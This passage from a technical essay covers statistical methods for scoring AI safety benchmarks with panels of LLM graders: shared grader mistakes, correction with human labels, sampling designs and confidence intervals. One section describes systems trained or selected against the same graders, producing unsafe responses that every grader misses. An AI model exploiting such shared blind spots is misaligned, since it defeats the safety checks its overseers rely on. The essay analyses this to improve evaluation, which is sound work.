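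Li, Yu and Li also measured how closely the panel's share of "toxic" labels matched the share among people. All 32 models matched it about as well as the labels of 1.5 randomly chosen people would. The five most accurate models did as well as 1.2 people. Replacing two of those five with models that erred differently raised this to 1.5, so five well-chosen graders were as good as all 32. The researchers chose the replacements using the same comments they measured the result on, so the gain would probably be smaller on new comments. They also picked comments evenly from five levels of toxicity, so their sample has far more borderline cases than a typical safety benchmark.

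### Shared mistakes on safety data

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about safety graders. It compared four published graders with human labels on 6,642 responses that four open models gave to harmful requests under adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to bypass the models' safeguards). On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the graders were right only slightly more than half the time.

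To test for shared mistakes, the researchers held out one grader at a time and selected the responses that all the others had mislabeled. If the graders erred independently, the held-out grader would be as accurate on these responses as it was overall. For three of the graders, accuracy dropped from 51–59% overall to 17–30% on these responses. On several kinds of request, the graders agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. Averaging their scores didn't produce a clear relationship with the human ratings.

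These accuracy figures are much too pessimistic for an ordinary safety benchmark. To save effort, people labeled only responses that a fifth automated grader had flagged as harmful. This left out the many plain refusals that graders get right and kept the false alarms that other graders are likely to repeat. People also counted partial compliance as harmful, even if the content was useless, so some of the shared "mistakes" may come from graders applying a different standard. But if that difference affects every grader in the same direction, it is still a shared bias that averaging can't remove.

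Using a different kind of grader may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares prompted language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster graders. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, one decision model made 92 errors. On those cases, 56% of the verdicts from three language models matched its wrong answer, twice the 28% expected if errors were independent. On other tasks, the median of three language models repeated 73 of the 84 errors that a decision model made with the most confidence. Because those 84 errors were selected for high confidence, the HealthBench figure is a better guide to the typical overlap.

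Averaging can also fail when one grader is wrong on the cases that matter most. *aipsy-judge* (2026), a paper on grading the psychological safety of chatbots, argues that disagreement in this area is structured and that averaging is the wrong response when one grader is an outlier on the dangerous cases. In the notation above, that grader has a large dⱼ concentrated on a few responses, and an equal average keeps a share of it. The paper also cites an earlier study of chatbot responses concerning psychosis, in which the panel agreed with clinicians about as well as its best single grader did (kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.74 for the panel and 0.75 for the grader).

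### Does averaging help anyway?

Averaging often fails because graders share the same mistakes. On Chatbot Arena, Messing found that averaging raised agreement with human voters by 5.5 percentage points when graders gave ratings, but by only 1.3 when they made direct choices. Ratings may have gained more because fifteen averaged ratings form a much finer scale than one rating from 1 to 5. The comparison was with a single grader and a single wording, which may not have been the best available, and none of the data concerned safety.

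An influential earlier study also favored panels. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, combined three small models, all now old, and compared the panel's labels with human ones. Kohli describes this work as comparing panels with the average grader, but its results list every grader separately, so a comparison with the best one is possible:

| Test | Panel | Best member | GPT-4 alone |
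|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (kappa) | 0.763 | 0.749 | 0.627 |
| TriviaQA (kappa) | 0.906 | 0.902 | 0.841 |
| HotpotQA (kappa) | 0.867 | 0.873 | 0.830 |
| Ranking of chatbots (rank correlation) | 0.778 | 0.730 | 0.667 |

The panel beat its best member on three of the four tests, but the two differed by at most 0.014 on the three question-answering sets. The panel's advantage over GPT-4, then the usual grader, was much larger. Verga and colleagues also found that graders tended to overrate answers from their own model. Averaging reduced this bias, which belongs in dⱼ because each grader favors a different model.

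The findings for and against panels are mostly compatible. An effective number of 2.18 means that averaging removes more than half of a typical grader's error variance, but the best grader may already do as well as the panel. In the invented evaluation, equal weighting cuts the graders' average prediction risk by 29%, but only to the level that grader A reaches alone.

Finding the best grader takes human labels. An evaluator who has none is usually better off averaging the graders than guessing which one is best, but agreement among the graders is no evidence that the average is accurate.

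### What human labels repair

A randomly drawn labelled subset keeps the corrected interval valid however many mistakes the graders share. The rectifier measures the panel's total average error, including b. In the version of the example with a human rate of 17%, the labelled subset would contain about 12 of the unsafe responses that every grader overlooks. With exactly 12, people would call 34 of the 200 responses unsafe, and the equally weighted panel would score them at 12.0%. With a tuned λ, the results would be:

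| | Human rate 11% | Human rate 17% |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected score | 11.0% | 17.0% |
| Standard error, human labels alone | 2.21 points | 2.66 points |
| Standard error, human labels and panel | 1.60 points | 2.28 points |
| Reduction from using the panel | 28% | 14% |

The corrected interval in the second column is 12.5 to 21.5%, centered on the right value. The shared mistakes halve the benefit of using graders but don't make the interval misleading. The correction works only if the labelled subset is large enough to reveal the shared mistakes, which is far from certain when those mistakes are rare.

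Labels from another system don't offer the same protection. Suppose the two columns describe two systems and the evaluator has labels only for the first. The panel scored that system at 12.0% and people scored it at 11.0%, so the rectifier is −1.0 points. Applying this rectifier to the second system lowers the panel's score from 12.0% to 11.0%, which is six points below the human rate. Correcting with the first system's error rates also gives 11.0%.

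A grader's accuracy can depend on which system it is grading and on the style of the responses. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, changed features such as response style in a single dataset and found that the share of harmful responses a safety grader missed could rise by as much as 24 percentage points. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one grader was right on 45% of one model's responses to plain harmful requests and 58% of another's. A new system with an unusual style could therefore cause the whole panel to make mistakes that earlier labels don't show.

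The correction also fails if the human labellers make the same mistake as the graders. It estimates the rate that human labels would give, so if ordinary annotators overlook some dangerous medical advice and the graders have learned from similar annotators, the rectifier doesn't correct the error. The interval would still have the right coverage for the rate based on annotators' labels, but not for the rate based on doctors' labels. Labellers should also not see the graders' verdicts, which might lead them into the same mistakes.

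Careless human labels cause the opposite problem and make the overlap look worse than it is. When a person labels a response wrongly, every grader that labeled it correctly appears to err at once. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise in the reference, with variance τ², adds τ² to the variance of every grader's apparent error and to the covariance of every pair. The measured correlation is then

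(φσ² + τ²) / (σ² + τ²)

If the true correlation between graders' errors, φ, is 0.2 and the noise in the reference labels has half the variance of a grader's errors, the measured correlation is 0.47. Nine graders that are equivalent to 3.5 independent graders would then appear equivalent to 1.9. Label noise is unlikely to explain the results for language inference, where each reference label combines the judgments of 100 people, but it could easily distort a safety study with one label per response.

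To fix this, Afrin and Shihab propose using two independent references. An evaluator could have two people label each response, then compute one grader's errors from the first person's labels and the other grader's from the second's. A slip by one person then affects only one grader's computed errors, so it doesn't inflate the covariance. This works only approximately for safe and unsafe labels, because a slip on any given response can go in only one direction. It also doesn't remove the effect of mistakes that both people make.

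### Systems trained against the same graders

The responses considered so far did not depend on the graders, but they would if a developer used the graders to train the system or to choose which version to release. Both practices favor responses that the graders wrongly approve of, so errors that used to cancel out on average become a bias.

Afrin and Shihab analyze a simple version of this. A system produces K responses to a prompt, and the one with the highest panel score wins. The winner tends to be a response that the panel overrates. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and apart from any constant offset for the prompt, the average overstatement is at most

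√(2v log K)

where v is the variance of the panel's average error, which equals σ² divided by the effective number of graders. With K = 32 and σ = 1, the limit is 2.6 for one grader, 1.8 for nine graders worth 2.18, and 0.9 for nine independent graders. Averaging does protect against this kind of selection, but correlation removes about half of the protection that nine graders should provide.

They tested this with small language models as writers and reward models as graders. A reward model gives each response a numerical score. A panel of four reward models was worth about 1.5 independent ones. With 32 responses per prompt, going from one reward model to four reduced the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one writer and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The quality of the chosen responses improved less. But they measured true quality with another reward model, so they would have missed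 any mistake it shared with the panel.

A second test used school mathematics problems with known answers. Panels of five reward models picked a correct response 2.8 percentage points more often than single reward models did on average, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 5.8. Neither the best single model nor any weighting rule clearly beat the plain average. Only 3% of the responses were correct because the model that wrote them was so weak, so the test provides little evidence about capable systems. A small trial with actual training was inconclusive.

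Developers can also exploit a benchmark without training, by testing many versions and publishing the best score. Messing estimated that a developer who submits 27 versions to an automated form of Chatbot Arena would gain 56 points on the site's rating scale with one grader and one wording, and 32 points with the average of three graders and five wordings. The calculation covers gains from noise and from the quirks of particular graders and wordings. It leaves out the advantage of a version that fools every grader, because averaging doesn't affect that.

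A system can produce unsafe responses that every grader on its panel misses. In the invented evaluation, suppose the developer makes the system discard any response that A, B or C would flag and try again until none of them would. Of the 168 labeled responses that no grader flagged, people judged four unsafe. If the new responses resemble those 168, about 2.4% of them will be unsafe. But all three graders will give an unsafe rate of 0%, and because they agree, the interval will have zero width under any of the earlier formulas for disagreement.

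MLCommons kept AILuminate's combining rule secret to make such tuning harder. A benchmark could also use graders that the developer did not train against. This helps to the extent that the new graders make different mistakes, but the studies above suggest that graders from different companies often make the same ones. Human labels collected before the training don't help, because the system has changed since. People would find about five unsafe responses in a fresh random sample of 200 from the retrained system.

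## How many human labels are needed, and which responses should people read?

When every grader misses the same 6% of responses, as in the example with a human rate of 17%, a random sample of 200 human labels will almost certainly reveal the mistake. A sample of that size can easily contain no examples of a rarer shared mistake, and the corrected interval then does not account for it.

### Shared mistakes too rare for the sample

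Suppose that 0.2% of a system's responses are unsafe in a way that every grader overlooks. The probability that 200 randomly drawn responses include none of them is

(1 − 0.002)²⁰⁰ = 0.67

The mistake therefore has a two-in-three chance of affecting neither the rectifier nor the standard error. An error of 0.2 percentage points hardly matters for a system with an unsafe rate of 11%, but for a system that the panel scores at 0.2%, it would mean that the true rate is twice the reported one.

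If an evaluator finds no such response in 200, the 95% upper bound on the rate is still about 1.5%. This is the solution to (1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, where p is the rate at which a sample of 200 would contain no such response 5% of the time. When n labels turn up none, the bound is roughly 3/n. By the same arithmetic, an evaluator needs about 1,500 labels for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of the 0.2% mistake. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets AILuminate's 0.1% limit for the top grade would take about 3,000 human labels with no unsafe responses.

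### Intervals for small counts

The usual interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors works badly here because the standard error is calculated from the same few unsafe responses as the estimate. A sample with too few of them gives an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow. With a true rate of 0.2% and 200 labels, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only 33% of the time, because a sample with no unsafe responses gives an interval of zero width.

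Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, have the same fault, because resampling 200 safe labels never produces an unsafe one. In simulations with fewer than 100 items, Arawjo found bootstrap intervals too narrow in nearly all cases, and recommends the Wilson interval for a single proportion.

In the invented evaluation, people called 4 of the 168 responses that no grader flagged unsafe, or 2.4%. The 95% intervals are:

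| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Normal | 0.1 to 4.7% |
| Wilson | 0.9 to 6.0% |
| Exact | 0.7 to 6.0% |

An exact interval is calculated directly from the binomial distribution and guarantees at least the nominal coverage whatever the true rate. It is the safest choice when people find few or no unsafe responses.

When an estimate combines several groups of responses, exact intervals become complicated, and a likelihood-based interval is a practical alternative. For each candidate overall rate, the evaluator finds the group rates that combine to give it and make the observed counts most probable. The interval includes every candidate whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also uses the likelihood, but adds limits on the grader's error rates, which can differ between kinds of output. These limits help only if they are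 correct, and the grader's error rates on a new system may fall outside them.

### Sampling by panel agreement

Having people read only the responses on which the graders disagree seems efficient. If all 2,000 responses in the invented evaluation follow the same pattern as the labelled subset, all three graders pass 1,680 responses, all three flag 140, and they disagree about 180. People reading the 180 disputed responses would find 60 unsafe ones. If the evaluator accepted the panel's verdict on the rest, the unsafe rate would be (140 + 60)/2,000, or 10.0%.

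Reading the disputed responses gives a rate of 10.0%, but the human rate is 11.0%, because the panel passed 40 unsafe responses and flagged 20 safe ones. The error is small only because these mistakes partly cancel. If the graders also miss another 6% of responses that are unsafe, the human rate is 17%, but reading the disputed responses still gives 10.0%, because none of the additional unsafe responses is disputed and people never see them.

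People must therefore also read responses that every grader passed. Each response needs a known, nonzero probability πᵢ of selection, and the evaluator divides its label by that probability:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ Yᵢ/πᵢ

where the sum runs over the labelled responses and N is the number of all responses. A response with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts for ten.

Lawyers searching large document collections face a similar problem. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, describes how reviewers sample both the documents that a search retrieved and those it did not retrieve, possibly at different rates. He warns that errors are particularly serious when a group is large and relevant documents are rare in it. Unsafe responses are similarly rare among those that every grader passed.

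With a fixed number of labels, the variance is smallest when each group's share of them is proportional to

(number of responses in the group) × √( p(1 − p) )

where p is the group's unsafe rate. The rates are 2.4% for responses that all graders passed, 85.7% for those that all flagged, and 33.3% for disputed ones. The products are 256, 49 and 85, so 200 labels divide into 131, 25 and 44. Disputed responses have about three times the chance of selection of unanimously passed ones, but most of the labels still go to the passed group because it is so large.

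| Design | Passed by all | Flagged by all | Disputed | SE, human rate 11% | SE, human rate 17% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw (typical) | 168 | 14 | 18 | 1.63 points | 2.29 points |
| Best split for 11% | 131 | 25 | 44 | 1.47 points | 2.34 points |
| Mostly disputed | 40 | 20 | 140 | 2.19 points | 3.98 points |

All three designs give correct estimates on average after reweighting. The best split has a standard error about 10% below that of a random draw, which would need about 253 labels to match it. But if the graders miss more unsafe responses than the evaluator assumed, the same split is slightly worse than a random draw. Concentrating labels on disputed responses loses nearly all the benefit of having graders, because each of the 40 labels in the passed group represents 42 responses, so one more unsafe response among those 40 raises the estimate by 2.1 points.

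Suppose people follow the best split and find that 3 of 131 responses are unsafe in the passed group, and 21 of 25 and 15 of 44 in the other two. The unweighted share is 39/200, or 19.5%, but this mostly reflects how the evaluator chose the sample. The weighted estimate is 10.9%. With the group sizes held fixed, the normal interval is 8.2% to 13.6% and the likelihood-based interval is 8.5% to 14.2%. The likelihood-based interval extends further upwards because three unsafe responses give little information about how many more the passed group contains.

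*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark, has already used a version of this design with one grader. It tests whether models with access to software tools carry out unethical workplace requests. Among cases with a substantive tool call, the grader classed 8.57% as combining a harmful call with a refusal or objection in words. People then labeled cases sampled according to the grader's verdict, and reweighting their labels gave an estimate of 12.9%, with an interval of 4.9 to 24.1%. The interval is wide because a few rare disagreements carried large weights.

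Agreement rates from such samples need the same care. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) checked 69 responses, chosen to fill a quota for each combination of setting and verdict. It reports precision and recall for each category instead of overall accuracy, which would mostly have reflected the quotas.

Pinterest uses a finer version of this method to measure how often users see content that breaks its rules. Each item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and a risk score (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). A small constant keeps the chance above zero for items that look harmless. A language model labels the daily sample, and people check part of its work. The sampling would work the same way in a safety evaluation, with the graders'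 average probability of "unsafe" as the risk score, but people would do the labelling.

Dobi and colleagues monitor the weights with an effective sample size, (Σa)²/Σa², where a is the weight of each sampled item. It is 173 for the best split above and 56 for the mostly disputed design. The measure ignores what the graders contribute, so it can reveal uneven weights but can't replace the standard error.

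Disagreement between graders is also a poor way, on its own, to choose which responses people should read. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best probability of selecting an item for human labeling is proportional to the standard deviation of its human label, given what is known about the item. In the paper's simulations, estimating this standard deviation from earlier labels and selecting items accordingly required about 10% fewer labels than random selection. Selecting by the graders' own uncertainty did about as well as random selection, and selecting by their disagreement did markedly worse.

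### How many labels does a given precision take?

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, starts from n\*, the number of human labels that would give the desired precision without any grader. If graders label all N responses and their combined label has a squared correlation of ρ² with the human one, the required number of random human labels is

n = N(1 − ρ²) / (N/n\* − ρ²)

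This is the PPI++ variance formula solved for n. As graders label more responses (N), the number of human labels needed (n) falls towards a minimum of n\*(1 − ρ²), so some human labels are always needed unless the graders predict them perfectly. With n\* = 200 and ρ² = 0.7, Kim calculates that 65 human labels are enough if graders label 2,000 responses. The minimum is 60, so adding more grader labels would reduce the number of human labels by at most five.

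The equally weighted panel in the invented evaluation has a ρ² of about 0.53. At an unsafe rate of 11%, the formula gives:

| Margin of error | Human labels alone | With panel, 2,000 responses | With panel, 12,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±3 points | 418 | 221 | 200 |
| ±2 points | 940 | 589 | 461 |
| ±1 point | 3,761 | not possible | 2,120 |

The margin of ±1 point isn't achievable with 2,000 responses, because labelling all of them would still leave a margin of about ±1.4 points. The ±1.4 points come from the choice of prompts, which labelling can't change.

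Kim also allows the share of labelled responses to differ between groups. In her calculations, this reduced the number of labels needed by up to 12.9% when graders predicted human labels very well in one group and badly in the other (ρ² of 0.8 and 0.1). With values of 0.6 and 0.3, the reduction was just over 2%. Her formula assumes equal variance in both groups. Grouping responses by panel agreement can give a larger reduction because the variances of those groups differ greatly.

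The main practical difficulty is that the evaluator has to estimate ρ² from a pilot study. If the pilot overestimates it, the evaluator will collect too few labels, so Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value. A pilot on an earlier, less safe system is especially likely to overestimate ρ², because ρ² tends to fall when the unsafe rate falls, as it did for grader A.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, show that this decline is hard to avoid. Applied to safety, their theorem implies that ρ² is at most one half if a grader agrees with people no more often than the system gives safe responses. The number of human labels needed can then fall by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), which is at most two, however many responses the grader labels. They prove that no unbiased method can do better using only the grader's verdicts and human labels on randomly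 chosen responses.

If a grader's rate of agreement with people is no higher than the share of responses that are safe, it makes at least as many mistakes as there are unsafe responses. Its mistakes are misses and false alarms, while the unsafe responses are misses and correct flags. Since the misses appear in both totals, there are at least as many false alarms as correct flags, so at most half of the grader's flags are right. The squared correlation cannot exceed the share of flags that are right multiplied by the share of unsafe responses caught, so it is also at most one half.

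In question answering, the theorem applies to a grader that is no more capable than the system under test. In safety evaluations, it can apply even to a very capable grader if the system is safe enough. For example, a grader that agrees with people 98% of the time can at most halve the labels needed for a system that is safe 99% of the time. The limit doesn't apply to grader A when 11% of responses are unsafe, because A makes fewer than half as many mistakes as there are unsafe responses. When 1% are unsafe, the limit does apply, and A reduces the labels needed by a factor of only 1.3.

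The limit also applies to PPI with graders' probabilities or a panel's average, if the recalibrated average satisfies the corresponding condition. Dorner and colleagues' theory covers safety benchmarks, but their main experiments use a multiple-choice exam and comparisons of chatbot answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, graders reduced the number of human labels needed by less than a factor of two, except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Sampling by group can exceed the theorem's limit, but in their tests, adding a grader to grouped sampling rarely reduced the number of labels needed by more than a factor of two.

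### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

An evaluator may prefer to label responses in batches and stop when the confidence interval is narrow enough or first falls below a safety threshold. Ordinary intervals are unreliable when used this way, because each look at the data is another chance for the interval to miss the true rate, and stopping at a favourable result makes the evaluator more likely to report one of those misses.

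Gao and colleagues instead construct a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true rate at once with a probability of at least 95%. Their method works roughly as follows:

1. Graders label each response as it arrives.
2. The evaluator computes a probability of human review from the graders' labels and all earlier human labels. It never falls below a fixed minimum.
3. A random draw with that probability decides whether a person reads the response. The evaluator reweights the label if there is one, and uses the graders' labels to reduce the variance.
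4. For every candidate value of the human rate, the method runs an imaginary series of bets that should not make money on average if the candidate is right.
5. The interval keeps the candidates against which the bets have not yet multiplied the initial stake by 20. If the candidate is right, the chance that they ever do so is at most 5%.

The guarantee comes from the random selection, not the graders' accuracy. Coverage held in simulations even when all three graders failed together on about 8% of items. The guarantee does require correct human labels and a system that doesn't change during the evaluation.

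On Chatbot Arena, the method needed about 870 human labels on average for an interval 10 points wide, compared with 1,100 for the best competing method. On news headlines that people had labelled as misinformation or real, it needed 616, compared with 742. The true rates in these tests were 62% and 55%, so the tests are weak evidence about the rare events that matter for safety.

Being free to stop at any time makes the intervals wider. In the simulation with 10,000 items and about 2,000 human labels, the final interval was 5.4 points wide, compared with 3.4 points for an ordinary interval, which requires a sample size fixed in advance. An evaluator who knows the budget and will analyse the data only once should use the ordinary interval.

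### When people disagree with one another

So far each response has had one human label, but people often disagree about borderline responses. The evaluator has to decide whether the score is the share of raters who would call a response unsafe, averaged over responses, or the share of responses that a majority would call unsafe. Suppose one rater in five would call each response in a certain tenth of the set unsafe, and nobody would call the others unsafe. The average share is 2.0%, but a majority of three random raters would call only 1.0% of the responses unsafe.

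To estimate the average share, it is better to have one person read each of many responses than to have several people read the same few. If disagreement between people caused 40% of the variance in the labels, 600 readings would give a standard error of 1.3 points when spread over 600 responses, and 1.9 points when three people read each of 200. A majority label needs all three readings of each response. In either case, it is useful to have several people read a small set of responses to measure how much they disagree.

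Extra human labels help more with some uncertain responses than with others. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates disagreement among people, which more labels can't remove, from uncertainty about how people would label a response, which more labels can reduce. Its model counts the grader's prediction as a certain number of human labels, then adds the real labels to that number. If ten people split evenly on a response, people would still disagree about it after ten more labels, but the first ten would already make the true split fairly clear.

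Lail tested this on 3,113 language-inference items, each labelled by 100 people. He sent a tenth of the items for additional labels. Choosing them by the grader's estimated ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing them by total uncertainty. But choosing the items with the fewest existing labels did about as well, because the grader was roughly equally unfamiliar with all the items. The grader's own confidence did not help. In a separate test with dice, its average reported confidence was 91 out of 100 when it had no information and 15 when its predictions were almost perfect.

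These tests aimed to improve the estimates for individual items, and none used safety data. To estimate an overall unsafe rate, the evaluator still needs to select responses at random with known probabilities. Responses that divide people should have a higher probability of selection because their labels vary most. Lail's distinction is most useful after labeling, when several people have read a response and remain evenly split. The evaluator should then check whether the policy is ambiguous before paying for more readings. Changing the policy also changes what is being estimated, so people and graders would have to label the responses again.

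### A reporting procedure

An evaluator can report a score from several graders in the following order. The numbers come from the invented evaluation with 200 random labels.

1. **Target.** State the system version, the prompts it represents, the policy and the human labelling procedure. For example, the target might be the share of responses to such prompts that one trained rater would call unsafe.
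2. **Panel.** Name the graders' exact versions, prompts and thresholds, and fix them before anyone sees the human labels. Say how the software treats unclear or badly formatted answers.
3. **Labelling design.** Give the number of human labels, each group's probability of selection, the number of unsafe responses found, and the rule for stopping. Report how often people disagreed and confirm that they did not see the graders' verdicts.
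4. **Scores for each grader.** Show the raw scores of 8.5, 12.0 and 15.5% beside the corrected scores of 11.5, 11.0 and 10.5%. Readers can then see how much the choice of grader mattered before the correction.
5. **Weights.** Give the rule and the result, here 0.51, 0.20 and 0.08 for the lowest variance. Say which labels determined the weights and whether the evaluator used cross-fitting.
6. **Error correlations.** Report the correlation for each pair of graders (0.48, 0.41 and 0.74) and the number of responses that every grader mislabelled (6 of 200). Give the count separately for responses that all graders passed, with an exact interval.
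7. **Final interval.** Report 11.2%, with a 95% interval of 8.2 to 14.2%, next to the interval from human labels alone, 6.7 to 15.3%. Use a likelihood-based interval if the counts are small, and a confidence sequence if the evaluator could stop early.
8. **Errors left out.** List mistakes that the human raters share, prompts unlike those in the test, and later changes to the system. If people found no shared mistakes of some particular kind, give the highest rate that the sample can't rule out, such as 1.5% for none in 200.
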